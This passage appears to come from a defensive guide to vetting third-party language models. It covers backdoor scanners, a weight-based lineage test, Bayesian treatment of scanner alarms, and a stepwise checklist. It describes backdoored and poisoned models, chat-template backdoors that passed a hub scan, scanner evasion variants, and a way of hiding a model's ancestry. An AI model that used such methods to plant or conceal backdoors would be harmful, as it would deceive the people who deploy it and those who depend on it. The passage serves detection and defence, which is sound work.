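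Computing these row scores requires a clean copy to subtract. Without one, Tanveer's scanner tries rare tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations and searches the model's outputs for commands. It labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

In a test of 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, "suspicious", so a "suspicious" label was slight evidence that a model was clean. The scanner never labelled a clean model "backdoored", but with only 17 clean models in the test, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 16%. Tanveer had also refined the rules on some of the same models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

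A reference copy does not help against origin tampering, because the maker's release is corrupt. An intruder who controls the maker's account could also replace the reference, though a copy saved before the break-in would avoid that problem.

### Testing a claimed ancestor

To choose a reference copy, an examiner has to know which model the suspect model came from, and the publisher may have named the wrong one. A *lineage test* checks whether two models share ancestry, meaning that one inherited weights from the other or both inherited weights from a third. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test that needs only the weights.

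Language models consist of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Part of that correction passes through two tables of weights, *W*ᵢₙ and *W*ₒᵤₜ. The test multiplies them to get one square table, *M*. In trained models, the diagonal of *M* tends to share a common pattern even when the models are unrelated. The test therefore removes the average of the diagonal:

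R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the number of rows, and *I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example, if *M* has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), the diagonal entries average −2. Subtracting −2 from each diagonal entry leaves the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1).

The test treats what remains of each block as a long list of numbers and measures how closely its direction matches that of the corresponding list from the other model. A program matches the blocks and averages the results into a score, which is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. In Thakur and Khoury's test on small language models, removing the shared part reduced the average similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

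Reordering the neurons in a block does not affect the lineage score, because the change to *W*ᵢₙ cancels the change to *W*ₒᵤₜ. But a row-by-row comparison would find differences almost everywhere. A high lineage score together with differences in nearly every row might therefore mean that someone has reordered the model's neurons, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

Thakur and Khoury compare the claimed ancestor with independently trained models that have the same number of blocks and width, and use the highest score as the threshold. If *n* such models are a fair sample, an unrelated suspect has at most a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold.

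For LLaMA-2, Thakur and Khoury found seven suitable models, so this method guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most one in eight. The actual rate may be much lower, given how far apart the scores were, but showing that would require more independent models. Adding descendants of the same few models would not help, because the descendants are not independent of each other.

### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

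The table gives the average lineage scores from small language models with about 30 million weights. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero to save space. *Distillation* trains a new model from fresh weights to imitate another model's outputs.

| Relation to the reference model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
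| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 0.937 |
| Distilled | 0.002 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 |

Results for public models were similar. The chat version of LLaMA-2 scored 0.995 against its base model, while CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336. The seven independent models all scored close to zero. Thakur and Khoury say they were all within 0.00005 of zero, but their table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. This does not change the ranking, but an examiner should set the threshold from the larger figure.

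A model made by averaging the weights of two others descends partly from each. In a test on simpler networks, the score rose with the reference model's share of the merge, and it separated all merges with a share of at least half from those with less. The score does not identify the other parent, so an examiner would have to test for that separately.

The low score for distillation is correct, since the student inherits no weights. The student may still inherit behaviour, as the experiments on subliminal learning suggest, so a score near zero does not rule out influence through training data. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students agreed with their teachers only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did, so the experiment did not test students that imitated their teachers closely.

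A high lineage score does not show that a model is clean. Someone who downloads Olmo 3, plants a backdoor and republishes it can truthfully say that the result descends from Olmo 3. An edit may also leave the score unchanged. Tanveer's change to Phi-2 affected only the vocabulary and output tables, which the lineage test does not use, so the edited model would still score 1.

The score also does not show which of two related models came first. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a publisher can try to hide a model's ancestry. In one small network, Thakur and Khoury reduced the score to the level of an unrelated model while increasing the network's error by only 1.5%.

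### From an alarm to a probability

How likely a flagged model is to be malicious also depends on how common malicious models are, as in the earlier example of a site with ten backdoored models among 10,000. The calculation is simplest in odds, which compare the number of malicious cases with the number of clean ones:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the model is malicious, divided by its probability if the model is clean. A result that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that the model is malicious.

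Düzgün's November 2026 scan found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 on Hugging Face. If a scanner detected 99% of malicious repositories and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01, or 99. Across the whole hub, the scanner would flag about five malicious repositories and 32,700 clean ones, so the probability that a flagged repository is malicious would be about 0.015%, or one in 6,600.

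The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. The share of models flagged, about 1.3%, is close to that in the example. These issues are warnings that have not been confirmed as attacks.

False alarms matter less where malicious items are more common. The scanner in *MalTotal* (2026) reported 1,553 of about 120,000 GitHub code repositories as potentially malicious. Reviewers judged 32.2% of these reports to be false, which implies about 500 false alarms. The share was this high even though the scanner wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the clean repositories and almost 1% of all the repositories were malicious.

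### Adding a second check

Suppose the team also checks whether a repository belongs to the organisation it claims to represent. Using invented figures, say 90% of malicious repositories and 1% of clean ones fail this check, so failing it has a likelihood ratio of 90. If the two checks are independent, a repository that the scanner flags and that also fails the identity check has about a 1.3% chance of being malicious. The team would have about 330 repositories to investigate instead of 32,700.

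The improvement depends on how good the second check is. A missing dataset entry has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so it would raise the probability only from 0.015% to about 0.025%.

Two checks are "independent" here if, among clean models, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely, and the same holds among malicious models. Two scanners with similar lists of dangerous functions are not independent. Suppose a second scanner also flags 1% of clean repositories, including 90% of those the first scanner wrongly flagged. If both scanners flag a repository, the probability that it is malicious rises only to about 0.017%. Multiplying the two published likelihood ratios would give about 1.5%, almost 90 times too high.

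Two checks can also miss the same attacks. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found 41 malicious models and ran four existing scanners on them. ModelScan detected 29% and PickleScan 56%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 31% of the models. If PickleScan caught everything ModelScan did, the pair would miss 44%, the same as PickleScan alone.

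A second scanner can help when the first cannot read a file. *Beyond F1* (2026) therefore distinguishes three possible outcomes of combining ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling: together they may detect more attacks, provide a verdict when one of them fails, or just give the same results.

Provenance checks can fail together too. An attestation adds little to a valid signature if one compromised build system could have produced both. Similarly, one attacker may have produced both the convincing description and the high download count on the false Privacy Filter page.

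### Why five is a lower bound

The estimate of one malicious repository in 655,000 comes from a scan for particular kinds of tampering in GGUF files. Searches for other kinds have found many more:

| Search | Malicious items found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Düzgün: GGUF tampering across all public repositories | 5 of 3,273,389 repositories | 1 in 655,000 |
| *Models Are Codes* (2024): malicious code in mirrored repositories | 91 models in 705,991 repositories | 1 in 7,800 |
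| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026): PyTorch and Keras models | 23 of 77,974 models | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case: models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 | 41 of 105,000 models | 1 in 2,600 |

The rates are not directly comparable because some searches counted models, others counted repositories, and one examined only formats that can carry code. *Models Are Codes* also includes proofs of concept, which may come from researchers rather than criminals. Even with these differences, the count of five GGUF repositories cannot be assumed to be complete.

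Each search could also miss attacks that its method was not designed to find. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, for example, researchers uploaded poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face, and one passed the completed security scan without a warning. Searches for malicious code do not find backdoors in weights. A scan on a single day misses repositories that the hub has already removed. Ali and Case found one model that opened a remote connection to an attacker and had gone undetected for three days.

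With Ali and Case's rate as the prior, an alarm from the hypothetical scanner would be correct about 3.7% of the time instead of 0.015%. If the repository also failed the independent identity check, the alarm would be correct about 78% of the time. A team should therefore not use the same prior for every model on the hub. A model reached through its maker's website should get a lower prior than a week-old repository found through a search, though nobody has measured how much lower.

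### An order of checks for an outside model

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance on AI data security. It recommends using reliable sources, tracking provenance, verifying integrity with cryptographic hashes, and authenticating changes with digital signatures. The guidance supports the first two steps below, although it is about data rather than the order in which to examine a finished model. The later steps are based on tests of individual checks.

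1. Identify the real publisher through the maker's own website, and choose an exact version. This step rests mainly on judgement. The look-alike page that HiddenLayer found shows why it comes first, but one case does not provide a detection rate.
2. Download the whole release once and verify its signature and digests with a key from another source. The mathematics of hashing and signatures supports this step.
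3. Inspect the files without loading them. The team should prefer safetensors to pickle, read the chat template and settings, and compare a GGUF file's length with its tensor table. The evidence for pickle scanners is measured but uneven: the four that Ali and Case compared detected between 29% and 93% of the malicious models.
4. Load the model in isolation, without credentials, and record what it asks the operating system to do. Ali and Case's monitoring system detected all 29 published evasion variants they tried and raised no false alarms on an independent test collection. Its median time was 12.3 seconds per model. It cannot detect code that never runs during the test, and other researchers have yet to confirm the results.
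5. If the model derives from another one, compare it with the original. For a fine-tuned model, this means a lineage test followed by a comparison of the weights. For a quantised copy, repeating the conversion is better where the publisher has supplied the necessary settings. Experiments support these methods, but on small collections of models.
6. Search for backdoors in the weights and behaviour. The measured detection rates come almost entirely from backdoors that researchers planted, so deciding how much time to spend on this step requires judgement.
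7. Limit what the model can do in service, and store the results with the digests and scanner versions. The team should repeat the relevant checks after every update. How strict the limits should be is also a matter of judgement.

The order puts easy, conclusive checks early and keeps the team from running unknown code before inspecting it. No experiment has compared this order with another. The team should stop at any step that produces a serious finding until someone has explained it, but a weak alarm from a scanner with many false positives may need only a closer look. For a model that sorts documents and cannot reach other systems, a team might reasonably stop after step 5. For an agent that can run commands or send messages, step 6 is worth the extra time, and the limits in step 7 matter even if the search finds nothing.
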